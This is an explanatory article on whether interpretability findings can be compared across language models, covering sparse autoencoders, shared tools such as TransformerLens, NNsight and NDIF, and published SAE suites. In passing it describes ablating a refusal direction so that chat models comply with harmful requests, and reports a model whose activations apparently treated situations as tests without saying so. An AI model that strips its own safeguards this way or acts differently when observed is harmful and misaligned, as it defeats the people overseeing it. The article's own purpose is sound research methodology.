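# Comparing interpretability findings across AI models through shared access interfaces

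## What it means for two findings about different models to be comparable

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model while it turns an input into an output. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A typical result is a claim that some quantity inside a particular model carries a certain piece of information, such as that the text is in French or that the model should refuse the request. Researchers mostly get such results one model at a time. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team builds a tool inside one model, usually from labelled examples, then rebuilds it from scratch for the next, and what the team learned about the first model is no evidence about the second.

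A shared access interface gives researchers the same commands for reading and changing the internals of many different models. Researchers have also published collections of ready-made measuring tools and common benchmarks. The hope is that two teams who use the same software on two different models can compare their results and learn something about the models. Whether they can depends on what "comparable" means.

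### The parts of a language model

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives each one a number from a fixed list. Model families use different lists, so the same sentence may be nine tokens in one model and eleven in another. The model turns each token into a vector (a row of numbers, often several thousand long) and passes it through a stack of layers.

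In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two main parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called the MLP then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector, and this running sum, called the residual stream, carries information from the first layer to the last. An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at a particular place, called the site, such as the residual stream after layer 12. The eleven models that Armstrong and colleagues studied have from 16 to 80 layers. Because models differ this much, researchers often give a layer's position as relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers.

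A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that researchers think a model represents internally. Single neurons, each of which is one number in the vector, tend to respond to several unrelated things, so most don't stand for just one feature. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In the simplest model of this, each feature has its own direction, and the activation is the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to each other, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap. A reading taken along one direction then also picks up features whose directions overlap with it, an error called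 interference.

In the smallest case, a network represents two features with a single number, using positive values for feature A and negative values for feature B. A alone at strength 3 gives 3, and B alone at strength 2 gives −2. A reader that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero recovers A, and one that does the reverse recovers B. If both features occur at once, the number is 1, so A looks weak and B looks absent. This happens less often when the features are rarer. Shi and colleagues show that as the features become sparser, the share of their variation that a reader with such a threshold leaves unexplained approaches zero, while any purely linear reader leaves at least half unexplained. They also point out that mixed neurons can appear without superposition, when feature directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons, so the neuron is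 a poor unit of analysis in either case.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to find a better one. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a release of such networks for Google's Gemma 3 models, an encoder and a decoder do the work:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

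x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation and f(x) is a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which the function σ sets to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the rebuilt activation x̂ is the weighted sum of the few directions in use, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active units, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Other versions penalise the sum of the units' values or keep only the K largest. L0 is the average number of active units per token. The fraction of variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture.

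A latent is one learned unit, and a dictionary is the full set of latents. McDougall and colleagues use the word "latent" to distinguish these learned directions from the features that the model itself may have, which matters whenever somebody reports having "found a feature". The loss favors accurate reconstruction from few active latents and contains no term for meaning. Researchers assign meaning afterwards by looking at the texts on which a latent becomes active.

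Reading a signal does not show that the model uses it, so researchers test this with an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an activation made to see what it causes. Refusal is the standard example. Researchers subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones and scale the result to length one, which gives a direction r. Replacing each activation x with x + αr, for a large enough strength α, makes a chat model refuse harmless requests. Replacing it with x − (x·r)r removes the direction and makes the model comply with harmful ones. When Armstrong and colleagues added each model's own direction, Gemma-2-9B refused 94% of harmless prompts and Llama-3.1-8B refused 99%. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale, where a successful readout supports a claim near the bottom and a claim near the top needs an intervention and a measured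 change in behaviour.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a task. In an induction circuit, for example, one attention head records the token before each position. A second head uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again.

### Who can look inside

All of this requires reading the models' activations. Anyone can do that with an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the learned numbers that define the network and researchers can run it on their own machines. Users of a closed model send text to the developer's servers and get text back. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Fidelity* that for most widely deployed models, users can get at best log-probabilities, the model's scores for possible output tokens. This is why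 researchers study an open model as a surrogate for a closed one.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for outside evaluators: black-box (sending queries and examining outputs), grey-box (seeing some internals, such as log-probabilities or hidden activations) and white-box (full access, including the ability to train the model further). It reports that evaluators often get only black-box access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even that is at the developer's discretion.

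Developers can study the activations of their own closed models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) translated activations of the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 into readable text before its release. They found signs that its activations represented some situations as tests, though its written output did not mention this. Evaluators also want to study activations. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research asks for intermediate activations by default wherever a model may be behaving differently during testing.

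Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that frontier companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes these agreements but judges them weaker than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. These arrangements cover a handful of organisations, so a graduate student who wants to compare the internals of two models still needs open weights for both.

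### Reproducible, comparable, universal

When people say a finding "holds up" across models, they may mean any of three things, and readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for another.

A finding is reproducible if repeating the analysis on the same model gives the same result. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility more narrowly, as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and uses "replicability" for consistent results across studies that collect their own data. The wider sense is more useful for language models because a result that holds when the code is rerun may not hold when someone trains a new dictionary on the same model.

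Findings about two models are comparable if a difference between them comes from the models and not from the tools. Measurement science has an older version of this idea. The vocabulary kept by JCGM, a joint committee of international measurement bodies, defines *metrological comparability of measurement results* as traceability to the same reference. In its example, the distance from the Earth to the Moon and the distance from Paris to London are comparable because both trace back to the metre, even though they differ greatly in size. Comparable measurements of two language models may likewise show that the models have little in common, and that would still be a good result. Interpretability has no agreed reference like the metre for measuring how much refusal there is in an activation, so researchers have to establish comparability more slowly, by ruling out the tools as the source of a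 difference.

Findings about different models can be hard to compare even when every model gets the same treatment. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) computed four measures of how much a model shares its representations between languages, for 21 models from five families. The measures disagreed, probably because of anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to bunch together in a narrow cone. Only one measure still correlated with how well skills transfer between languages after they controlled for model size, family and variation between tasks. One cannot safely attribute scores on the other three measures to language sharing, even though the same code produced them for every model.

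Agreement between findings about two models deserves as much suspicion as disagreement, because it too can come from the tool. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on open Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with randomized weights. Another language model then wrote descriptions of sampled latents and used them to pick out the tokens on which each latent was active. In many settings, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. A random network has learned nothing, so much of the score must reflect the text and the architecture. Two models could both yield easily described latents for that reason alone. A finer measure did separate trained from random networks.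 In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a broader range of tokens, while in random networks latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

A finding is universal if it appears in independently trained models. Comparable measurements can support or refute a claim of universality, but researchers must also decide what counts as the same finding in different models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so "layer 3, head 1" in one model has no natural counterpart in another. He proposes five ways components might correspond: what they do, where they sit (in absolute or relative depth), when they appear in training, how they connect to other components, and what region of weight space they occupy.

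Models can be similar in one respect and differ in another. Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine random seeds for each. The heads appeared at very similar points in training, after about a thousand steps or two billion tokens, but their positions in the model varied considerably more, especially between sizes. Anyone asking whether such heads are universal would therefore have to specify in which respect, such as timing or position.

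### A refusal feature at layer 20

An example with invented teams and results shows how many conditions two findings must meet to be comparable. One team studies a model with 42 layers, the number in Gemma-2-9B, and another studies a model with 32, the number in Llama-3.1-8B. Each team trains an SAE on the residual stream after layer 20, then collects 100 harmful requests that its model refuses and 100 harmless ones that it answers. For every latent, each team computes the share of refused prompts on which the latent is active minus the share of answered prompts on which it is active. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) uses a score of this kind on real models. The first team finds a latent active on 92 refused prompts and 4 answered ones, a score of 0.88, and reports a refusal feature. In the second team's SAE, no latent scores above 0.3, and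 that team reports that there is no refusal feature.

The two models may handle refusal differently, but the findings could also differ because of the depth at which each team looked. Layer 20 lies 48% of the way through the first model and 63% of the way through the second. If refusal is easiest to read near the middle, the second team looked too late, and layer 15 would have been a closer match. Matching relative depth is only a sensible guess, though. Armstrong and colleagues could work with the refusal direction at 50% depth in nine of their eleven models, but in Qwen2.5-72B the direction worked only at 75%, and in Mistral-7B it was too weak at half depth to serve as a reference.

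The dictionaries may also differ in size. Suppose the first has 65,000 latents and the second 16,000. McDougall and colleagues note that narrower SAEs completely miss some features that wider ones capture. A small dictionary might also fold refusal into a broader latent, perhaps one for formal replies, which would score badly because it would also be active on many prompts the model answers. The random seed alone can also change which features a dictionary learns, because training starts from random numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 latents were shared across seeds. With a different seed, the second team might therefore find a refusal latent, and the first might lose the one it has.

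The tokenizer and the prompt format determine which activation the teams read. Chat models wrap each request in a template of special markers, which differs between families, and the clearest sign of a coming refusal may be on the last marker in one model and on an earlier token in another. Joad and colleagues chose both the layer and the token position separately for each model, which is a good way to find refusal but means that the site differs across models. The wording of the refusal also matters. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the latent that carries the causal effect on refusal promotes the word that opens the refusal, "As", in several spellings and in Chinese. A tokenizer that splits such an opening differently could spread the same behaviour over other tokens.

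The remaining possible explanation is that the models themselves differ. The second model might spread refusal over several directions or compute it at another stage. But failing to find a refusal latent is weak evidence for such a difference. A ranking of latents always has a top entry, so concluding that none matches depends on a cut-off that somebody chose. A model can also have a working refusal direction that no single latent matches. Armstrong and colleagues found a direction at half depth that controls refusal in each of the two real models whose layer counts are used in the example.

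Real reports of absence have the same ambiguity. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes a search through all 32,768 latents of a dictionary for a marker of confabulation, or making up answers. The search found latents for refusal but nothing similar for wrong answers, where the strongest latents tracked topic and phrasing. The dictionary came from the base model, but the search was run on the version trained to follow instructions, so a marker may exist that the dictionary lacks. The marker may also not exist. On one account from 2025, the model declines to answer by default, and recognising a name suppresses that default. A made-up answer would then occur when the default is wrongly suppressed, and may have no marker of its own.

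### The argument from shared access

A shared interface could shorten this list of rival explanations. The argument has six premises. Its conclusion is that when two teams study two models through the same interface, we can learn about the models from the differences and agreements between the teams' findings.

1. The same command does the same thing in each model. If both teams request the residual stream after layer 20, both get the same kind of quantity from the same point in the layer's computation, and both count layers the same way. (McDougall and colleagues count from zero, so their layer 20 is the twenty-first.) A command that removes a direction removes it by the same operation in both models.

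2. The teams build their dictionaries alike. They use the same type of site at a corresponding depth, the same number of latents, the same L0, the same loss and similar training text. This is the premise that would dispose of dictionary size in the refusal example.

3. A dictionary gives the same latents when somebody trains it again on the same model. The refusal latent is then a fact about the model, and any competent team would have found it whatever seed it started from.

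4. There is a rule saying which latent or component in one model answers to which in another. Latent 2191 in one dictionary has nothing to do with latent 2191 in the next. The rule might go by what the latents respond to, by what they cause, or by one of Trott's other respects, but it has to exist before "the same feature" or "no such feature" has a definite meaning.

5. Scores mean the same in each model. A firing-rate difference of 0.88, or a dictionary that explains 90% of the variance, expresses the same degree of the same property in both. Psychologists have a similar requirement for questionnaires, which they call measurement invariance: before comparing two groups' scores, one checks that the questions measure the same trait in both.

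6. The models studied are the ones the claims are about. Two teams with open models can compare those two models. If they go on to write about language models in general, or about a closed commercial product, they also assume that what they saw carries over.

Not every comparison needs all six premises. Two teams that compare only how well their dictionaries reconstruct activations don't need the fourth, because they never have to match one latent with another. A claim that two models share a refusal circuit needs the fourth premise, and also the third if the circuit's components are latents.

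## What a shared access interface makes the same

The first premise was that the same command does the same thing in each model. Commands refer to places in a model's code, and developers organise their code differently. Most researchers run open-weight models with *transformers*, a software library from Hugging Face. In that library, the list of layers is at `model.transformer.h` for GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` for Llama. A script written for GPT-2 stops with an error on Llama, which wastes some time but doesn't mislead anyone. Scripts that run on both models but return different kinds of quantity are more dangerous, because researchers may compare the results without noticing the difference.

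### Rewriting the model or wrapping it

Toolmakers have tried two ways around this. Up to version 2, Neel Nanda's TransformerLens loaded each published model's weights into its own general-purpose transformer, so every model had the same parts under the same names. For example, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` gave the residual stream as it left the sixth layer in both GPT-2 and Llama. A hook is a function that runs when the model reaches a given point, receives the activation there, and can return a modified version.

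The drawback was that somebody had to write each new architecture into the library by hand. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) describes any divergence from Hugging Face's version as a latent source of bugs and says that support for new models lagged behind the field. Version 2 launched with roughly two dozen model families.

NNsight, built by a team centred at Northeastern University, leaves a model's original code unchanged. It wraps every module of the network, and researchers read and change the modules' inputs and outputs through the wrappers. It works on any network written in PyTorch, the standard framework for neural networks. Because NNsight keeps the original code, it also keeps Hugging Face's inconsistent module names.

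The two designs have since converged. In April 2026, TransformerLens 3.0 stopped rewriting models and began running Hugging Face's own code, with an adapter for each architecture that maps its modules onto a common set of parts. Larson counts 48 architectures and 9,000 models at release, and the project now lists more than 50 architecture families. Coverage is thinner than these totals suggest. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* lists a verification status for each model, but checks are still under way, and the test of text quality covers only English. There are also adapters for Mamba, a kind of model without ordinary attention heads, but the main verification suite excludes it because the suite requires transformer parts.

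### From a few lines of code to a remote model

NNsight can also send an experiment to a model on somebody else's hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, demonstrate this with Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". With shortened names, the core of their experiment is:

```
with model.trace(text, remote=True):
    mlp16.input[:, -1, chosen] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
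```

The second line sets three chosen neurons in the layer 16 MLP to 10 at the last token. The third line saves the model's output. With this change, the model continues the prompt with "lie".

In the 2024 design, no computation runs while Python reads these lines. Each mention of an activation produces a placeholder, and each operation on a placeholder adds a node to what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph. They write the model's own computation as a graph C = (V, A, E), where V is the set of values, A is the set of operations, and E is the set of arrows from values into operations and from operations to their results. The experiment is a second, smaller graph of the same type, and two kinds of arrow connect it to the first. A getter carries a value from the model into an operation of the experiment, and a setter carries a value from the experiment into an operation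 of the model. The combined graph may not contain a loop, so an experiment cannot use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 within the same pass.

When the block ends, the following happens:

1. NNsight writes the graph out as text in the JSON format and sends it to the server of the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service that the US National Science Foundation funds.
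2. A router passes the request to the service that runs the chosen model. A very large model is split across many processors, each with a slice of the weights, and the request goes to the head processor first.
3. The head sends the whole graph to all the others, and they run the model together. Where the experiment needs a complete vector, they gather the pieces, apply the researcher's operation, and split the result again.
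4. The head collects the values marked with `save` and puts them in storage. The researcher's computer receives a notice and downloads them.

In version 0.8.4 of nnsight, released in November 2026, the researcher's code now runs interleaved with the model, and reading an output gives the actual vector once the model has computed it. The commands look much the same, and `remote=True` still sends the work to NDIF.

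NDIF hosts a selection of open-weight models. Its operators load them in advance, and all users share one running copy of each. Llama 3.1 405B is the standard example of a model that needs many processors. Users cannot change the weights, and the server accepts only approved operations, so one person's experiment cannot interfere with another's. Users can still imitate a change to the weights by changing the outputs the weights produce.

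### What the builders hope for

A stored intervention graph fully describes what a researcher did to a model. Others can keep it under version control, share it, or rerun it without copying the original computing setup. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that outside groups otherwise struggle to reproduce experiments on models spread over many machines. They also encourage companies to offer this kind of access to closed models without releasing the weights.

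Reproducing results is hard even on small models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats a 2024 study of how models choose between a fact they have learned and a false statement in the prompt. The original code was public but scattered over several branches, and many scripts needed significant changes before they would run. The replicators used TransformerLens for both original models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and ran the same experiments on a third, Llama 3.1 8B. A common interface makes it easy to add a model, but the replicators still had to repair the code around it.

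The builders' case also rests on model size. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to run, far more than most university groups have. In *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, the builders argue that an interface like theirs is probably the right one for open models this large. In their speed tests, NDIF was faster than a dedicated machine for models of about 3 billion parameters or more, mainly because users didn't have to wait for the weights to load.

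To show the need, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight transformers, drawn from the citations of a 2024 review. For each paper, they looked up the largest studied model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much better open models were available. The median open model released in 2019–2020 was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 that ratio had grown to 10.3.

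The survey ends in 2024 and shows a gap, but not its cause. The people who compiled it say only that engineering barriers may contribute. In the TransformerLens documentation, Nanda tells newcomers that plenty of important problems need only a small model and a free online notebook. Researchers who follow that advice add to the gap even if they have the hardware to study larger models.

### One line for GPT-2, Llama and Gemma

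NNsight's wrappers keep each model's own module names. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) standardizes them with a thin wrapper on top of NNsight and a list of renaming rules for each architecture. For GPT-2, the rules turn `h` into `layers`, `attn` into `self_attn` and `transformer.ln_f` into `ln_final`. For Llama, they mostly move `model.layers` up a level. `model.layers_output[5]` then reads or sets the output of the sixth layer in more than 50 model variants, including GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. The original model code still runs, and the old names still work.

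A renaming rule can point to the wrong module, so nnterp runs four checks when it loads a model:

1. Each module's output has the expected shape.
2. The attention probabilities sum to 1.
3. An intervention changes the model's output.
4. Skipping layers preserves causality, so that values still flow only from earlier computations to later ones.

Such checks are meant to catch changes like the one in version 4.54 of *transformers*. Before then, a Llama or Qwen layer returned a tuple whose first item was the block of activations, so researchers wrote `output[0]` to get the block. Since 4.54, the layer has returned the block itself, so `output[0]` still runs but selects only the first prompt in the batch.

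Suppose a researcher runs 32 prompts at once and sets `output[0][:] = 0` to see how much a layer matters. Under the old version, this zeroes the layer's output for all 32 prompts. Under the new one, it zeroes only the first prompt's output, so the average effect falls to about a thirty-second of what it was and the layer looks unimportant. Reading the output is also affected, because `output[0][:, -1]` used to return the last token's vector for each prompt and now returns the last number in each token's vector for the first prompt. Python reports no error in either case. A team that upgraded between studying two models could have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for a difference between the models.

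According to Dumas, the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, and nnterp's checks caught it on the first day. Similar bugs are still possible in current versions of nnsight, where a GPT-2 layer returns a plain block but an attention module returns a tuple, so `output[0]` is correct for the attention module and wrong for the layer. Commands such as `layers_output` always return the block.

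Dumas describes the checks as sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness. They test whether a command reaches a working module of the right shape, but two vectors can have the same shape and name and still be different quantities.

### One model, several sets of activations

This can happen even within one model. By default, TransformerLens 2 altered a model's weights as it loaded them, in ways that leave the predictions unchanged and make some analyses easier. One such step concerns layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part of a layer reads it:

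LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/s + β

Here μ is the mean of the numbers in x, s is their standard deviation, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The next step multiplies the result by a matrix W and adds a constant b. Since both steps are linear in γ and β, the library can fold these into the matrix:

W·LN(x) + b = W′·(x − μ)/s + b′, with W′ = W·diag(γ) and b′ = Wβ + b

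The original and processed models give the same output, but the activation just after the normalisation is LN(x) in the original and (x − μ)/s in the processed one.

A second step, centring, changes the residual stream itself by adjusting the weights so that each vector has a mean of zero. For example, the vector (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, −1, 0), and its length drops from 3.7 to 1.4. The model's predictions stay the same because layer normalisation would have subtracted the mean anyway. But an SAE trained on one version and applied to the other gets input it was not trained on.

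TransformerLens 3 leaves the weights as published unless the researcher asks for the old processing, which its migration guide calls the biggest change in behaviour. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends processed weights for splitting a prediction into the contributions of individual components, and raw weights for matching Hugging Face's outputs. Two papers that both report "the residual stream after layer 12 of GPT-2, read with TransformerLens" may therefore have measured different vectors.

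Rounding adds smaller differences. According to TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, the largest gap between the wrapped model and Hugging Face's original is usually under 0.00005 with 32-bit numbers and the plain implementation of attention, under 0.0005 with a faster attention routine, and under 0.01 with the 16-bit format bfloat16. For a rewritten model, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a half-precision test on Mixtral in which the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token. If one token's logit is 0.01 too high and another's is 0.01 too low, the odds between them shift by a factor of e^0.02, or about 2%. That shift matters little unless the two tokens are nearly tied.

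A gap of this size can hide a bug, so the maintainers test for one by running both versions with 64-bit numbers. If the gap came from rounding, it shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, and if it came from a bug, it does not shrink. The common causes they list include an adapter mishandling how the model encodes positions, how its attention heads share keys and values, or whether it scales its embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token).

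Software outside the interpretability libraries can also affect a model's activations and outputs. *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16* (2025) compares two copies of a 30-layer model that were converted to bfloat16 in different ways. All 273 blocks of weights matched, yet the activations diverged further from layer to layer. In *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, users reported that Hugging Face's code and vLLM, a program for running models fast, gave different log-probabilities. The differences nearly disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

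### What stays different under identical commands

Even with the same library, version and settings, two models differ in ways no interface removes.

The tokenizer determines which piece of text a position refers to. In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues copy an activation from the end of "Colosseum" in one prompt to the end of "Louvre" in another, and the model then places the Louvre in Rome. They identify the two positions by number, as tokens 5 and 6. On a model that splits "Colosseum" into more pieces, the same numbers would point to the middle of the word. Some tokenizers also add a marker at the start of the text, which moves every position by one. Tokenization affects scores too. nnterp tracks an answer by its first token, which might be " London" in one model and "Lon" in another, and the probability of "Lon" also includes every other word that starts that way.

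"Layer 20" is at different relative depths in models with different numbers of layers, as in the refusal example. The phrase is ambiguous even within a single model, because libraries number layers differently. Hugging Face's list of hidden states begins with the embeddings, so its entry 20 is the output of the twentieth layer, while `blocks.20.hook_out` in TransformerLens is the output of the twenty-first.

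Width, the number of entries in each activation, changes what counts as a strong result. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular) between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. That is 0.036 in GPT-2 small (768 dimensions) and 0.016 in Llama-3.1-8B (4,096 dimensions), so a similarity of 0.05 is close to chance in GPT-2 but about three times the typical chance value in Llama. Activation vectors also differ in length between models, partly because Gemma models multiply their embeddings by a constant. Adding a direction at strength 10 changes a vector of length 20 proportionally much more than one of length 200.

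Models differ in the type of normalisation they use and where they apply it. Llama's version rescales without subtracting the mean, so centring its residual stream would change its predictions, though centring does not change GPT-2's. Placement matters more for the first premise. Most current models normalise the residual stream before attention, and in these models the TransformerLens hook for the input to attention returns the stream before normalisation. OLMo 2 normalises after attention, and in such models, according to the library's documentation, the same hook returns the residual stream after attention. This is a counterexample to the premise, since the same hook returns different quantities in different models. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* contains a similar confusion. It lists `attn.hook_out` once as the output of attention and once as the residual stream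 after attention, which is that output plus everything already in the stream.

Comparisons of circuits across model families have to allow for differences in attention design. In GPT-2, each head has its own keys and values, the vectors it uses to find and copy information from earlier tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, four heads share each set, so disabling one set of keys disables four heads. DeepSeek's recent models compress keys and values together, and TransformerLens does not offer the usual separate hooks for them. Other models have layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens. An induction head in such a layer cannot find an earlier occurrence outside the window, so a test on long texts would miss a head that works well on short ones.

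Some models replace the single MLP in a layer with many, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. "Neuron 394 in layer 16" then refers to a different neuron in each expert. Routing can also turn small errors into large ones. If the last expert picked scores 0.501 and the next scores 0.499, an error of about 0.002 can swap them and send the token through a different expert. An intervention in an earlier layer can also cause a swap, and its measured effect then includes the effect of the swap as well as that of the change itself.

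Numerical precision has a small direct effect and determines how often such swaps happen. It also restricts comparisons between models of very different sizes, because a team that runs a small model with 32-bit numbers may only have enough memory to run a large one in a 16-bit format.

Chat templates can matter more than anything else on this list. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) examines why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judges 9.11 to be larger than 9.8 in a chat or question-and-answer format but answers correctly in a simple format. The SAE features active in the two formats overlapped by only 10% at layer 7 and by 80% at layer 10. The study covers one error in one model, so these percentages may not carry over to other tasks. But two teams asking that model the same question in different formats could have found almost entirely different features at layer 7. Models that require different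 templates have this difference in format from the start.

### What a specification could fix

Researchers could agree on a specification, a list of details they must report with every published finding. The table shows which details it would need to include and how a second team could use them.

| Difference | What to record | What a second team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Number format, attention routine, library versions | Use the same settings |
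| Weight processing | Each step applied when loading | Use the same settings |
| Chat template | Full token sequence and the position read | Copy it on the same model; test several formats on another |
| Tokenizer | Name, token numbers, any added markers | Choose prompts that both models split alike |
| Layers | Index, where counting starts, total number | Convert to relative depth and test neighbouring layers |
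| Width | Dimensions and typical vector length | Rescale strengths and compute a chance level for each model |
| Normalisation | Type, and whether the site lies before or after it | Choose a site with the same role |
| Attention | Heads, shared keys and values, window length | Restrict the comparison to what both designs have |
| Expert routing | Experts used for each token | Separate tokens whose route changed |

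Recording precision and weight-processing settings solves most of the problem, because researchers chose those settings and others can choose them again. Stating the version number would not have prevented the 4.54 bug, but it would have let readers identify which results to recheck. In *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user could report a changed output usefully because they had lists of the exact package versions from before and after the change.

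The other rows mostly describe how developers built the models, and no setting makes Llama's tokenizer behave like GPT-2's. Researchers can record these differences, but they still have to test whether a difference explains their result. This is easy for depth, because they can repeat the measurement at several layers, but hard for expert routing, because a model with a single MLP per layer has no experts to switch between.

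An intervention graph already records part of this, since it lists the modules and every operation on them. The graph alone would not show that the meaning of `output[0]` had changed, or which number format the host was using. Teams using the same hosted model on NDIF share these conditions because they use the same running copy, at least until its operators upgrade the software. A specification should therefore require the date of a remote run along with the graph.

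## Published feature dictionaries: Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope

The second premise was that teams studying different models build their dictionaries in the same way. Most teams download published dictionaries, because building a full set for a modern model takes too much computing power and storage. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the work behind Google DeepMind's first public suite took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and filled about 20 pebibytes of disk space (some 22 million gigabytes). The premise therefore depends on whether the few groups that publish suites made the same choices, and mostly they did not.

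### Four suites

Gemma Scope covers every layer of Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs. Most come in several versions with different L0 values, which brings the total to over 2,000.

Llama Scope, also from 2024, is a suite of 256 dictionaries for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The model has 32 layers, and each layer has four types of dictionary, each in two widths. Meta developed the model, but Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, credits the suite to the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

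Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 for five sizes of Gemma 3, in both base and chat versions. Every layer has SAEs at three sites, each in two widths and with two L0 targets. The five base models have 188 layers in total, which gives 2,256 SAEs, and the chat models have the same number. At four depths in each model (about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85%), researchers can also choose from more widths and a third L0 target.

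*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, presents 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Each group has one SAE for each layer of its model, for a total of 544. Two of the models are mixtures of experts.

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by | Google DeepMind | OpenMOSS team, Fudan University | Google DeepMind | Qwen team, Alibaba |
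| Models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Qwen3: 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5: 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B |
| SAE sites | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | Residual stream |
| Transcoders | One set, for 2B | Every layer | Every layer | None |
| Widths | 16k to 1M | 32k, 128k | 16k to 1M | 32k to 128k |
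| L0 | Several versions | 50 | Targets from 10 to 150 | 50 or 100 |
| Activation rule | JumpReLU | TopK, converted to JumpReLU after training | JumpReLU | TopK |
| Training text | Gemma 1 pretraining mix | SlimPajama, a public collection | Gemma 3 pretraining mix, plus conversations for chat models | In-house pretraining mix |
| Extreme activations | Vectors rescaled; start, end and padding tokens left out | Vectors rescaled | As in Gemma Scope | Longest vectors filtered out |
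| Base or chat | Mostly base | Base | Both | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B |

Some design choices make dictionaries difficult to compare even within a suite. For its two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen-Scope offers a width of 32k with an L0 of 50 and a width of 128k with an L0 of 100. A researcher who finds a refusal latent in the larger dictionary but not in the smaller one can't tell whether the width or the L0 caused the difference.

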